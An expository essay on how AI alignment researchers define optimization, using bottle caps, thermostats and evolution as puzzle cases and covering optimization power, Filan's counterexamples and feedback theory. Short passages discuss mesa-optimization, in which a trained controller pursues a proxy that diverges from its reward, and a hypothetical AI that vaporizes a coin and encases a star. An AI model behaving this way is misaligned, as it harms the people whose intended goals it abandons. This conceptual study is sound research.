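# Thermostats, bottle caps and evolution as puzzle cases for teaching what optimization is

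## Optimization, optimizers and why borderline cases are used to teach them

Optimization is a process that moves something toward states that rank high on some measure. A courier optimizes a delivery round by making it shorter, and a computer program optimizes a function by finding the input that gives the lowest value. The concept is important in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, argues in *Defining optimization* that the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to strongly optimize their surroundings. Dovetail also acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition of optimization, and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it".

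People who teach optimization rely on three borderline cases. A bottle cap is a rigid lid that keeps water in a bottle. A thermostat switches heating on and off to keep a room near a chosen temperature. Evolution by natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations.

### The textbook meaning

In computer science, an optimization problem consists of a set of options and an objective function, which gives each option a score. An optimization algorithm returns the option with the best score, or one close to it. Gradient descent is the usual example. In an MIT lecture, the mathematician Gilbert Strang introduces it as the central algorithm of deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

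Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* works through a very small instance, a program that looks for the square root of two. The options are the real numbers and the objective function, which the program tries to make as small as possible, is

f(x) = (x² − 2)²

This is never negative, and it is zero only where x² equals 2. The program begins with a guess, say 1.0, and computes the slope of f there, 4x(x² − 2), which is −4. A negative slope means that f falls as x grows, so the program raises the guess by a small fraction of the slope's size. With a step size of 0.001, the next two guesses are 1.004 and about 1.008. After roughly 1,300 rounds, the slope is nearly zero and the program stops at 1.41421356.

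Flint points out that if someone overwrites the guess while the loop is still running, the program continues from the new value and reaches the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or return a wrong answer. The essay overstates this by counting every number the computer can represent as a workable starting point. Where the program ends up depends partly on the starting guess. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root. A guess of exactly 0 stays where it is, because the slope there is zero, and a guess of 30 overshoots by more at each step and never settles.

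The example is easy to classify because a programmer wrote down the objective function. Most physical things don't come with one. An engineer can score a nail factory by its output relative to its costs and use that score to improve it, but another engineer might choose a score that favors fewer accidents. Cooling metal is a harder case. When a smith cools hot metal slowly, its atoms settle into low-energy arrangements, and programmers have copied this process in an algorithm called simulated annealing. The program is an optimizer by the textbook definition, but it is unclear from that definition whether the metal is one too.

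An observer can always supply an objective afterwards, so doing this doesn't help identify optimizers. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe an objective that scores 1 if a thing behaves exactly as it actually does and 0 otherwise. By this rule, every brick is a perfect optimizer of behaving like a brick, which they remark is neither interesting nor useful to know. Dovetail doesn't think such trivial targets seriously threaten attempts to define optimization, but expects a good definition to explain what is wrong with them.

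### Three questions that newcomers run together

Someone who asks whether a thing "is an optimizer" may be asking whether an optimizer shaped it, whether it is itself optimizing, or whether it is useful to describe it as optimizing.

An image classifier, a neural network that labels photographs, shows how the answers can differ. A training algorithm adjusted the numbers inside the network until it made few mistakes, so an optimizer shaped it. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this gives the network a purpose but generally not a goal. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it, which an ordinary classifier doesn't do. People may still naturally say that the network is "trying to recognize the dog", and that description is good enough for someone sorting holiday photographs.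 It is little help to an engineer who wants to know why the network mistakes a certain rug for a dog, and who would learn more from a description of the patterns the network responds to.

How useful a description is therefore depends on who is using it and what that person already knows. One example is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a thing's behavior by supposing that it has beliefs and aims. This can work without establishing what goes on inside the thing.

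Under most definitions, a system can undergo optimization without any particular part of it doing the optimizing. Dovetail's note *Optimizer* warns that the "-er" makes it easy to assume otherwise. When a robot moves a vase across a room, the robot is the optimizer and the vase is what it acts on. A tree that keeps growing upward after losing a branch can't be divided this way, and *The ground of optimization* argues that it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree optimizes and which part is optimized. Dovetail suggests a rough test, in which a region of a system is likely to be an optimizer if changing that region makes the difference between optimization and none. The test can fail, since one can construct systems in which changing any single part has this effect but changing several parts together does not.

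### A practical reason for wanting an answer

Daniel Filan, the alignment researcher whose short essay brought the bottle cap into the discussion, wanted a definition of optimization for a practical reason. Filan worried that people write code containing optimizers without realizing it. Suppose an engineer uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to produce a controller, which is a neural network that takes in observations and returns actions. The engineer knows that the training process optimizes, but may not know that the finished controller also optimizes, choosing actions that score well on a measure that has so far tracked the reward. In a new setting the measure and the reward may diverge, and the controller could then bring about outcomes nobody wanted. Filan wanted a way to detect this kind of optimization by examining the program before anyone runs it.

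Hubinger and colleagues wrote their paper about this possibility, which they named mesa-optimization after a Greek word chosen as the opposite of "meta". They worry partly that the optimization may have the wrong objective and partly that it may arise without any programmer intending it.

Watching the controller perform well is not enough to rule this out. Evan Hubinger explained why in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), using the example of an engineer who trains a network on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. One network might learn to reach the exit and another to reach green arrows. The two would behave identically throughout training and differ only later, in larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere in the middle. Similarly, Hubinger said, a network that searches for good actions and one that only has a set of rules of thumb can produce the same results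 in training and then behave differently.

Filan countered that predictions about behavior might be easier to make, since training mostly selects for behavior and researchers knew little about the insides of neural networks. Hubinger accepted the premise but replied that when two networks behave alike in training, only the training process's biases toward certain internal structures, such as simpler ones, can determine which network emerges. Reasoning about those biases requires some idea of what an optimizer looks like inside. This is a good argument for studying mechanisms, though it assumes that researchers can say what to look for.

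An engineer with Filan's worry has to find out whether the controller runs a search, and also whether that search picks actions for their effects on the world. Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, distinguishes in *two senses of optimizer* between running an optimization algorithm and optimizing one's environment. A program that solves linear equations and inequalities to find the cheapest plan does the first, but its answers don't push the world in any particular direction unless someone connects it to the world in an inventive way. Skalse's example of the second is a simple learning agent that keeps a table of how well each action has worked. It comes to steer its environment reliably without any optimization algorithm inside, though picking the best entry in a table is arguably a tiny search. A commenter replied to Skalse that a harmless system of the first kind will not usually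 turn itself into one that steers its environment, but that further training could turn it into one.

### What newcomers bring with them

Learners bring existing intuitions about agency to these distinctions. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 women students a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a door, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one saw animate beings, and 19 told a connected story, typically with a bully and a pair of lovers. The remaining student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end.

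The experimenters had arranged the movements by hand, so the students were arguably picking up a plot that was really there. In a further experiment, 44 students saw the film in reverse, and all but two again reported human actions, though their stories varied much more. That result is weakened by the questionnaire, which had asked them what kind of person each shape was. Heider and Simmel admitted using some human terms in their own summary of the film, because a purely geometrical one would have been too complicated to follow. One reason people find it hard to give up talking about purposes is that it simplifies descriptions.

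A second line of research concerns teleological explanations, which explain a thing by its purpose. In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, Kelemen (1999) showed 16 university students and 48 schoolchildren pictures of prehistoric animals and nonliving things, and asked them to choose between a physical explanation and a purpose. For example, a rock might be pointy because "stuff builds up over time" or so that animals would not smash it. Children were more willing than adults to accept purposes for both living and nonliving things. When Kelemen first told a new group how such objects form, only the fourth graders changed their answers.

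How early and how widely children do this is open to argument. In an experiment described in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, the psychologist Frank Keil found that most seven- and eight-year-olds preferred to explain the green of plants by a purpose and the green of emeralds by a physical cause. Kelemen objected that the wording of the purpose explanation, that being green "helps there be more of them", suits living things better than stones, whatever the child thinks about purposes. Schachner, Kelemen and colleagues later found the preference for purposes in China too, which is evidence against attributing it to Western religion.

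Education weakens the habit of seeing purpose where there is none, but doesn't remove it. For *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen and two co-authors asked scientists from leading American universities to judge explanations as true or false, some of them under time pressure. Those who were rushed accepted more explanations that wrongly cited a purpose, but stayed accurate on control items. Overall, the scientists accepted fewer of these explanations than undergraduates and other members of the public did, but no fewer than humanities scholars. *Means to an end*, a more recent study of moral reasoning, reproduced the effect of time pressure.

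None of these experiments involved people learning about optimization, so their implications for teaching are inferred. It seems reasonable to infer that learners who judge an unfamiliar case quickly will tend to see purpose in it, and that they may still do so after memorizing a definition. If so, a teacher learns little about a learner's understanding from the answer "yes, that's an optimizer."

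### Deconfusion and the use of a borderline case

Alignment researchers call the kind of progress they want here "deconfusion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Nate Soares described deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old wonders how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were hardly less confused. Georg Cantor and others later supplied coherent concepts. In Cantor's arithmetic of sizes, 8 plus infinity is the same infinity, but infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the child can't subtract it from both sides. Soares stresses that people can pass such an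 improvement on, so an ordinary student today thinks more clearly about infinity than those mathematicians did.

Soares then admitted that "optimization" had not reached this stage, and that explaining the word without talking nonsense would take care. Newcomers still run into this difficulty. In a forum thread, *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, one asked whether there was an accepted threshold. Someone replied that this is "kind of an open research question", gave a rough rule of thumb, and pointed to the bottle cap and Flint's essay. The questioner came away suspecting that the difference was one of degree.

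A borderline case is an example that a concept neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes, or one that competent users of the concept disagree about. Such cases are useful in teaching because clear examples can hide a learner's reasons for classifying them. The square-root program has a written objective, it recovers from interference, a person designed it, and everyone finds it useful to describe it as minimizing something. A learner can correctly call it an optimizer for any of these reasons, so the teacher cannot tell which one the learner used. Definitions have a similar weakness, since a learner can repeat one and still judge by feel.

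A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom when pushed, but it contains no objective and examines no alternatives. A learner who calls the ball an optimizer is relying on that recovery, while one who refuses probably thinks an optimizer must contain a representation of its goal, and now has to state that requirement. Competent people also disagree about such systems. Dovetail is willing to count them as optimizers, if boring ones, whereas the definition in Hubinger and colleagues excludes them. A clear non-example, such as a brick, would not have revealed this difference because both sides reject it.

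The case cannot settle who is right, and sometimes it is better to stop looking for a single verdict. Skalse, for example, proposed calling a system that steers its environment "consequentialist" or "goal-directed", which would leave "optimizer" with only one of its two meanings. The vocabulary is still unsettled. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a short guide to the group's own usage, defines "optimization power" as optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had earlier used the same phrase for a measure of how improbable an outcome is.

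## The bottle cap and definitions by results

The simplest way to define optimization is by its results. On this view, a system optimizes an objective function to the extent that the function reaches much higher values than it would if the system were absent or doing something random. The baseline is what would have happened in that case. A chess player who wins counts as optimizing for a win, because someone who moved the pieces at random would almost certainly have lost.

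People can apply the definition without knowing what goes on inside the system, and it allows for degrees. Filan, who spelled it out to argue against it, found versions of it in the work of Yudkowsky and the researcher Caspar Oesterheld.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's version, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, yields a number. Calculating it takes a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and some way of measuring how many there are. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

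optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes)

The score is in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. If the outcomes are not equally likely, the score uses the probability of doing at least this well by default instead of the share.

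Alex Altair explains in a *draft introduction to optimization* that each additional bit halves the remaining share of outcomes, so scores stay small even for tiny targets. Hitting a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits. Altair also notes that chance alone can produce a positive score. Half of all random outcomes land in the better half of the ranking and score at least 1 bit, so a low positive score means little.

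The bottle cap can be scored this way in a room divided into 1,000 cells of equal size, one of which is the inside of a bottle. A water molecule is equally likely to be in any cell, and the bottle ranks highest. If the molecule is in the bottle, only one outcome in 1,000 is at least as good, so the score is −log₂(1/1,000), or about 10 bits. For a million molecules that move independently, the chance of finding all of them in the bottle is 1/1,000 to the millionth power, so the score is a million times as large, about 10 million bits.

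Adding up scores in this way works here only because every molecule is where it should be. It can fail otherwise, as in Altair's example of three coin flips ranked by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, one for each coin. Two heads and a tail score only 1 bit, rather than 2, because four of the eight possible sequences have at least two heads.

### What the number measures

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described two tasks that each call for a string of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighboring digits may differ. In the second, the string must be a music file that plays a nice song. Only two strings complete the first task, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, roughly the same as the bottle cap. Many more strings would complete the second task, so it scores fewer bits, even though it is much harder than the first, which takes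 only a few lines of code.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who already sees the short program that solves it. Someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed would find it harder than the second. People judge how impressive a solution is by the effort of finding it, and Yudkowsky thought impressiveness should be built from the simpler notion of optimization power. With the bottle, one person's decision to screw on a lid kept in all the molecules at once.

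The score therefore depends on how small the target was relative to the possibilities, not on how much work or thought went into hitting it. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI scores about 1 bit, even though it vaporizes the coin and then encloses a star in machinery to power its efforts to check that the coin is gone.

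Yudkowsky interprets the score as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be if no optimization were going on, which makes a high score strong evidence that an optimization process produced the outcome. This interpretation fits the bottle, since anyone who found all the water in a room collected in one small container would suspect that a person had put it there. But the score is then evidence about how the water got there and gives no reason to single out the cap. A commenter also pointed out that a score of 10 bits is evidence that there was no optimizer nearby if any such optimizer would have achieved at least 100.

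The score also grows with the amount of material. A cap on a full bottle scores twice as much as an identical cap on a half-full one. Similarly, a later reader noticed that a machine scores 3 bits for solving a puzzle with eight possible states and 6 bits if it solves the puzzle twice, though it is no stronger than before.

### Choosing the baseline

The figure of 10 million bits assumes that without the cap, the molecules would be scattered evenly through the room. If the bottle instead stands on a table for an hour, and each molecule would have a 99 percent chance of still being inside without the cap, the cap's score is about 0.0145 bits per molecule, or 14,500 bits for the million. If evaporation is negligible but someone knocks the bottle over half the time, an open bottle would either keep all its molecules or lose them all together. The cap's score is then 1 bit.

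It is hard to say which of these baselines is the right one. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the same difficulty when it asks what counts as a random try in the claim that some solution would take a million of them to find. For the bottle, a random try might mean scattering the water at random or replacing the cap with a random lump of plastic. Altair accepts that there isn't always an objective answer and that the score depends on what one wants to measure against. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was less satisfied, arguing that working out the default is "the entire problem". In the commenter's example, getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but the measure can reflect this only if someone has already worked out how likely tacos are in each place.

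The difficulty is smaller for some systems than others. Abram Demski, the alignment researcher who thought of the bottle cap example, observes in *Selection vs Control* that an ordinary optimization algorithm has an explicit set of options, so one can compare its output with an option drawn at random. But a guided missile flies only one path, so an observer has to decide what else could have happened.

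Demski later made a related point about Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any particular turn but can predict that they will arrive. One might measure the friend's optimization power by comparing the actual route with random turns at every intersection. The visitor doesn't expect random turns, so constructing this baseline means forgetting that the friend is heading for the airport while keeping every other belief fixed. That requires already knowing which part of the scene is the agent, so Demski thought such a baseline was better suited to checking a suspected agent than to finding one.

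### Filan's case against the definition

Filan published the bottle cap argument in August 2018. A bottle with no lid, a loose lid or a lid with a hole in it will probably lose its water through evaporation or because someone knocks it over. With the lid screwed on, the water stays inside much more reliably, so by the baseline definition the lid is optimizing for the water to stay in the bottle. Filan denied this, and described the lid as just a rigid object designed by an optimizer that wanted the water to stay inside. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* presents the same case in terms of possible futures: a very small change to the bottle drastically reduces the number of states the water can later reach, yet nobody would say that the change added an optimizer.

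Filan admitted that the cap was not a very compelling counterexample, because Yudkowsky had a way to exclude it. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, it only makes sense to treat a thing as an optimizer if doing so shortens the description of what happens and there is no better description that leaves optimization out. A coin that always lands heads is very successful at landing heads, but one can simply say that it always does so, without supposing that it wants to. Similarly, "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply than any account of its aims would.

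Filan was uncomfortable with this solution. Some systems pursue an objective imperfectly, in complicated ways that are still easy to predict from their source code, and Filan thought these should surely count as optimizers. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the condition depends on what the observer knows, since a sufficiently powerful mind could model human brains like the moving parts of a machine and might not need to think of humans as having goals. For Filan's purposes this is a serious defect. An engineer who has a trained controller's code can compute exactly what it will do, so under Yudkowsky's condition the engineer could not call it an optimizer, even though this is exactly the situation in which the answer matters.

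One reader of Filan's essay was happy to accept that optimizers exist only in the minds of observers. The reader compared bacteria to the bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which also are born, travel, grow, split, merge and die. People would find the bubbles lifelike too, the reader argued, if they didn't understand how bubbles work and couldn't make more at will. Filan replied with the example of UCB, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are uncertain. Filan could understand a machine running UCB down to the physical level and build another one, and it would still seem to be running an optimization algorithm. The reply shows that understanding a mechanism needn't dispel the impression that it optimizes, but it doesn't explain what about the mechanism creates that impression.

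Scoring changes instead of states also excludes the cap. Altair's draft subtracts the starting score from the final score, so water that was in the bottle all along adds nothing. But preventing a loss adds nothing either. A goalkeeper who makes ten saves in a scoreless match leaves the score unchanged, yet few people would say the goalkeeper did no optimizing.

### The liver and the bank balance

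Filan chose a second example, the liver, to which the reply about simple descriptions would not apply, because a liver is a complicated physical system that is hard to describe. If Filan's liver were missing or behaved very differently, Filan would die and earn no money, and the bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of the body works, it is also hard to think of anything the liver could do instead that would make the balance much higher. By the baseline definition, then, the liver is very good at optimizing Filan's bank balance.

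Filan considered it more accurate to say that the liver detoxifies substances, makes proteins and produces chemicals needed for digestion. The liver is connected with money because evolution produced it in the course of producing creatures that reproduce, and many of the qualities that help people reproduce also help them earn money. Good digestion is also necessary for earning anything. *The ground of optimization* avoids the problem by considering only the whole system that includes the liver.

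The liver is a better counterexample than the bottle cap, but a defender of Yudkowsky can reply that assuming it optimizes for money does little to help predict what it does from hour to hour, and assuming it keeps the body healthy helps more. A reader suggested making this into a rule, under which the liver is better regarded as optimizing health because it affects the bank balance only through health.

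The same reader saw that the rule goes too far if nothing limits it. The liver affects health only through its effects on the blood, and one could continue down the chain until the liver was optimizing for exactly the physical effects it has. Any object, even a brick, perfectly optimizes for an objective defined that way, so the objective is trivial. The reader proposed limiting the rule with a penalty for complicated descriptions, but a description that seems complicated to a layperson may be simple to a medical scientist. The layperson would then say that the liver optimizes for health, and the scientist would say that it optimizes for detoxification. This brings back the dependence on the observer that made Filan uncomfortable in the case of the bottle cap.

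### Three attempts at repair

Several readers tried to save the definition by adding to it. One proposed that a result far above the baseline shows only that a system is downstream of an optimizer, and the system needn't be one itself. This fits the cap well. Hubinger and colleagues also identify the optimizer as the human designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle. Yudkowsky had allowed for the same idea when he described a Toyota Corolla as an optimized object.

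Filan objected that the revised definition still includes too much. There would be no Holiday Inns without the earth's crust or natural selection, but neither was caused by an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns. The reader responded by adding that the optimizer must be among the system's causes. This excludes the crust, which is much older than the hotel chain. It probably also excludes the liver, since livers evolved long before bank accounts existed. The new definition is a reasonable test of whether an optimizer shaped something, but it can't explain what an optimizer is, because applying it requires already being able to recognize the optimizer among the causes.

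A different reader proposed that an optimizer must have some awareness of a system's state, at least two ways of affecting it, and a connection between what it senses and what it does that tends to increase an objective function. The cap senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver senses the blood, which is a very poor guide to the bank balance, so it can't be optimizing the balance, though it might be optimizing something about the blood. *Selection vs Control* gives a similar account of what the cap lacks, and Demski suggests that someone could invent a measure of "control power" on which bottle caps would score very low even if they did their job extremely well.

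This improves on the baseline definition because it explains why the cap seems so unlike an agent. Its weak point is the word "options". The reader conceded that bubbles in boiling water would count as optimizers for finding low pressure if we said they had the option of moving elsewhere, and was content for the definition to be fuzzy there. But we could just as easily say that the cap has the option of popping off. To explain why it doesn't have that option, we need an account of what makes something an option for a system, and that account will probably have to refer to how the system works.

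The third proposal compares the ordinary cap with a superintelligent one that is determined to stay on its bottle and has arms and manufacturing equipment. People would have little hope of getting it off. When nothing disturbs the bottles, both caps keep all the water in and score the same number of bits. But the superintelligent cap would succeed in far more circumstances, including ones in which someone was trying to defeat it.

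Another reader asked how to count or weight circumstances. At some tasks, such as staying in one place for a year, a boulder outperforms a human being under most conditions likely to arise. This objection is weaker against the comparison of the two caps than against the general rule. The superintelligent cap stays on wherever the ordinary cap does and in many other situations, so it ranks higher under any weighting. A boulder and a human being each succeed where the other fails, so their ranking depends on the weights, and choosing weights is much like choosing a baseline.

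### A real optimizer that fails the test

The cap and the liver pass the baseline test without being optimizers for the outcomes in question. Filan later realized that one could also construct a genuine optimizer that fails the test. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who challenged the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In a typical case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist has implanted a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him if she had decided against it. The chip never activates. Alice could not have avoided shooting Bob, yet she seems responsible because she decided to do it herself.

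In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan applies this to the board game Go. In the example, Filan is playing fairly well, by imagining the consequences of moves and choosing those that make a win more likely. Filan doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind Filan and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing very badly. Shin is the better player, so Filan's side would be more likely to win if Filan were absent or randomly rearranged. By the baseline definition, Filan is not optimizing to win and could even be said to be optimizing to lose. This is clearly wrong, since Filan is searching for winning moves and finding them.

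The example is most damaging to versions of the definition that compare the result with what would really have happened without the system. Suppose random moves would win one game in a million and Shin would win 99 games in 100. If the baseline is random play with nobody standing by, a win by Filan counts as about 20 bits. If the baseline is Filan's actual absence, which brings in Shin, the same win counts as about 0.01 bits. Excluding the backup from the baseline could protect Yudkowsky's measure, but it requires deciding which parts of the surroundings to ignore. That decision is much easier for someone who already regards Filan as the optimizer than for someone who is trying to find out.

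A commenter doubted that the counterexample succeeds. If Filan only wanted that side of the board to win, then failing to let Shin take over was a mistake, and the low score is fair. If Filan wanted to win personally, or to have fun, then Shin's presence is irrelevant and Filan was optimizing well for that goal. The commenter recognized that one can excuse any behavior by choosing a suitable goal afterwards, and proposed allowing only goals that are simple to state.

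The commenter went on to explain that this reply has trouble with agents who are mistaken. Suppose a woman has spent her life in a room with a button. She loves paintings, and people outside have given her overwhelming evidence that the button creates beautiful ones, so she presses it regularly, but it actually destroys them. An observer who inferred her goal from the results would conclude that she wanted to destroy paintings. To avoid this, the observer has to consider how pressing the button would turn out across all the situations she might be in, given her evidence, which requires assigning probabilities to those situations. Using the observer's own probabilities would make anyone who started from different assumptions look foolish, while using the woman's requires finding out what she believes.

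Filan's Go player is mistaken in the same way, since Filan does not know that Shin is there. The commenter's defense works only if the observer takes this ignorance into account, which requires considering what the player believed and was trying to do as well as the results.

### What Filan thought was missing

Filan later reviewed the 2018 essay for the forum where it had appeared, and still endorsed it. Filan saw its main contribution as the question of how to define optimization well while avoiding these counterexamples. Filan did not think the essay had started a fruitful public conversation, and thought any value it had came from changing how other people thought about optimization. A reader who nominated the essay for review credited the bottle cap with helping to motivate the emphasis on internal structure in the paper by Hubinger and colleagues.

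The review also describes the essay as expressing a view that shapes Filan's research: "agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". Filan wanted a definition that referred to those workings, or at least corresponded to them, and knew of nobody who had developed one.

The original essay contains a hint of what Filan had in mind. Filan calls gradient ascent, the uphill counterpart of gradient descent, an optimization algorithm because one can tell that each step improves the objective a little. Turning this into a general test would take more work, because the square-root program would pass when it starts from 1 and fail when it starts from 30, though its code is the same in both cases.

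## The thermostat and correction by feedback

Unlike the bottle cap, a thermostat senses the temperature and responds to it. Because it does this with very little machinery, it raises the question of whether steering toward a value is enough to have that value as a goal.

### How the loop works

A simple thermostat measures the room's temperature with a sensor and compares the reading with the set point, the temperature someone has chosen on the dial. A switch turns the heater on if the reading is too low and off if it is not. The heater changes the room's temperature, which changes the next reading. Engineers call this negative feedback because information about the remaining error returns to the device, which acts to reduce that error.

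A small simulation shows what the loop can do. Suppose that it is 5 °C outside, and that at each step the room loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature, T, and the temperature outside. The heater adds 2.5 °C per step when it is on. The next temperature is therefore

T − 0.1 × (T − 5) + heat

where heat is either 2.5 or 0. The set point is 20 °C, and the thermostat turns the heater on whenever the reading is below it.

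If the room starts at 15 °C, it loses 1 °C in the first step and gains 2.5 °C from the heater, so it reaches 16.5 °C. The next three steps take it to about 17.9, 19.1 and 20.2 °C. The heater then goes off, the room falls to 18.6 °C, and the heater comes on again. From then on the temperature stays between 18.5 and 21 °C, with the heater on for about three steps in five. Without the thermostat, the room would settle at 5 °C with the heater always off and at 30 °C with it always on.

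The thermostat's rule doesn't include the weather or the walls. If the temperature outside falls to 0 °C, the heater runs about four steps in five instead of three, and the room still stays close to 20 °C. A timer that kept running the heater three steps in five would let the room cool to about 15 °C.

An open window is a harder test. Suppose it raises the loss to three tenths of the difference. The heater now stays on all the time, and the room cools to about 13.3 °C, where the loss equals the 2.5 °C that the heater supplies. An observer who looked only at the temperature might conclude that the device was holding the room at 13 °C. The heater's behavior is better evidence, because a device with a set point of 13 °C would turn the heater off from time to time.

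### The room or the reading

Suppose the window is closed again, but someone has tampered with the sensor so that it reads 3 °C low. When the room is at 20 °C, the sensor shows 17 °C, so the heater stays on until the room reaches 23 °C. The room settles near that temperature, varying between 21.2 and 23.7 °C, while the reading stays close to 20 °C as before.

One can describe this device as trying to keep the room at 20 °C and failing because of false information, or as trying to keep the reading at 20 °C and succeeding. The second description fits the view of feedback in Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, which argues that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. On this view, a thermostat controls its reading, and it warms the room only because that usually raises the reading.

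The first description better explains why the owner would call a repairer. Nobody would call the thermostat a success if someone jammed its sensor at 20 °C, because the reading would stay on target while the heater never came on and the room cooled to 5 °C.

Watching the thermostat can't show which description of its goal is right. It responds to the room only through the temperature reading, so both descriptions predict the same switching in every situation. Hubinger's example involved two maze-solving networks that behaved differently once the mazes changed, whereas this is a single device described in two ways.

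### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) was an early and influential defense of the idea that machines like this have purposes of their own. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback.

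Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behavior without looking at a thing's internal structure. Behavior is active if the thing supplies the energy for it. Active behavior is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the thing stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully. A clock does not, although a clockmaker designed it for a purpose, because its hands are not moving toward any final condition. A gun does not either, since people can fire it at random.

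"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by the remaining error. A frog's strike at a fly does not qualify, because it is too fast for the frog to correct midway. A thermostat with its heater fits the definition well. The definition also removes an old objection to talk of purposes, that it makes a future state the cause of a present one. The heater comes on because of the present error, not because the room will be warm an hour later.

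Feedback does not guarantee success. The essay describes a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard and swings more and more widely until it misses. The same can happen in the simulated room. Suppose a device can both heat and cool. At each step it supplies the 1.5 °C that the room loses at 20 °C, plus 2 °C for every degree the room is too cold, or minus 2 °C for every degree it is too warm. If the room is 1 °C too cold, the next step leaves it 1.1 °C too warm, the one after that 1.21 °C too cold, and so on. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared the machine's swings with the tremor of patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback of this kind.

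The weak point of the account is the phrase "may be interpreted", which the essay calls vague. But the account is still relevant to the tampered sensor. If a thing's purpose is the state from which it measures its error, the thermostat's purpose is a reading of 20 °C, because only deviation from that reading affects the switch.

A thing that behaves purposefully may have a different goal from its maker's. Suppose the owner of a house wants it at 20 °C and a child turns the thermostat's dial to 25. The device now steers toward 25 °C, the owner still wants 20, and the designer only wanted a product that holds whatever temperature the dial shows. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an AI textbook, calls the thermostat an agent with preferences embedded in it, even though it arguably doesn't know that it has them. The section adds that an agent's preferences are often its designer's,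 but that some agents acquire preferences while running. The thermostat's designer supplied the rule, and the last person to turn the dial supplied the temperature. It is reasonable to say that the device has the goal, in the sense that it does the steering, but this doesn't imply that it cares about the result.

### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, went further and ascribed beliefs to a thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set point, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and in between leaves it as it is. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it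 believes.

McCarthy conceded that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly being provocative. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is easily legitimate but only just useful. One modest benefit is that the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, which differ greatly in how they measure and represent temperature.

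Repairs provide the best examples. The upstairs of McCarthy's own house was too hot because a valve was stuck, so a controller had "tried" to turn off the flow of hot water but "couldn't". He had wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold, but neither was mistaken. McCarthy also wanted to say that a thermostat still knows the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, since this tells the repairer that the fault isn't in the thermostat. Saying that the thermostat with the tampered sensor has a false belief about the room also helps the repairer locate the fault. McCarthy noted that anyone who wants to allow for thermometer errors should describe the device as having beliefs about the actual temperature.

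The philosopher John Searle rejected McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. He held that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. If thermostats had beliefs, he argued, minds would be everywhere, and the theory couldn't explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver. He accepted that people say things like "the thermostat perceives changes in the temperature", but he considered this a metaphor that comes naturally because tools are extensions of our own purposes.

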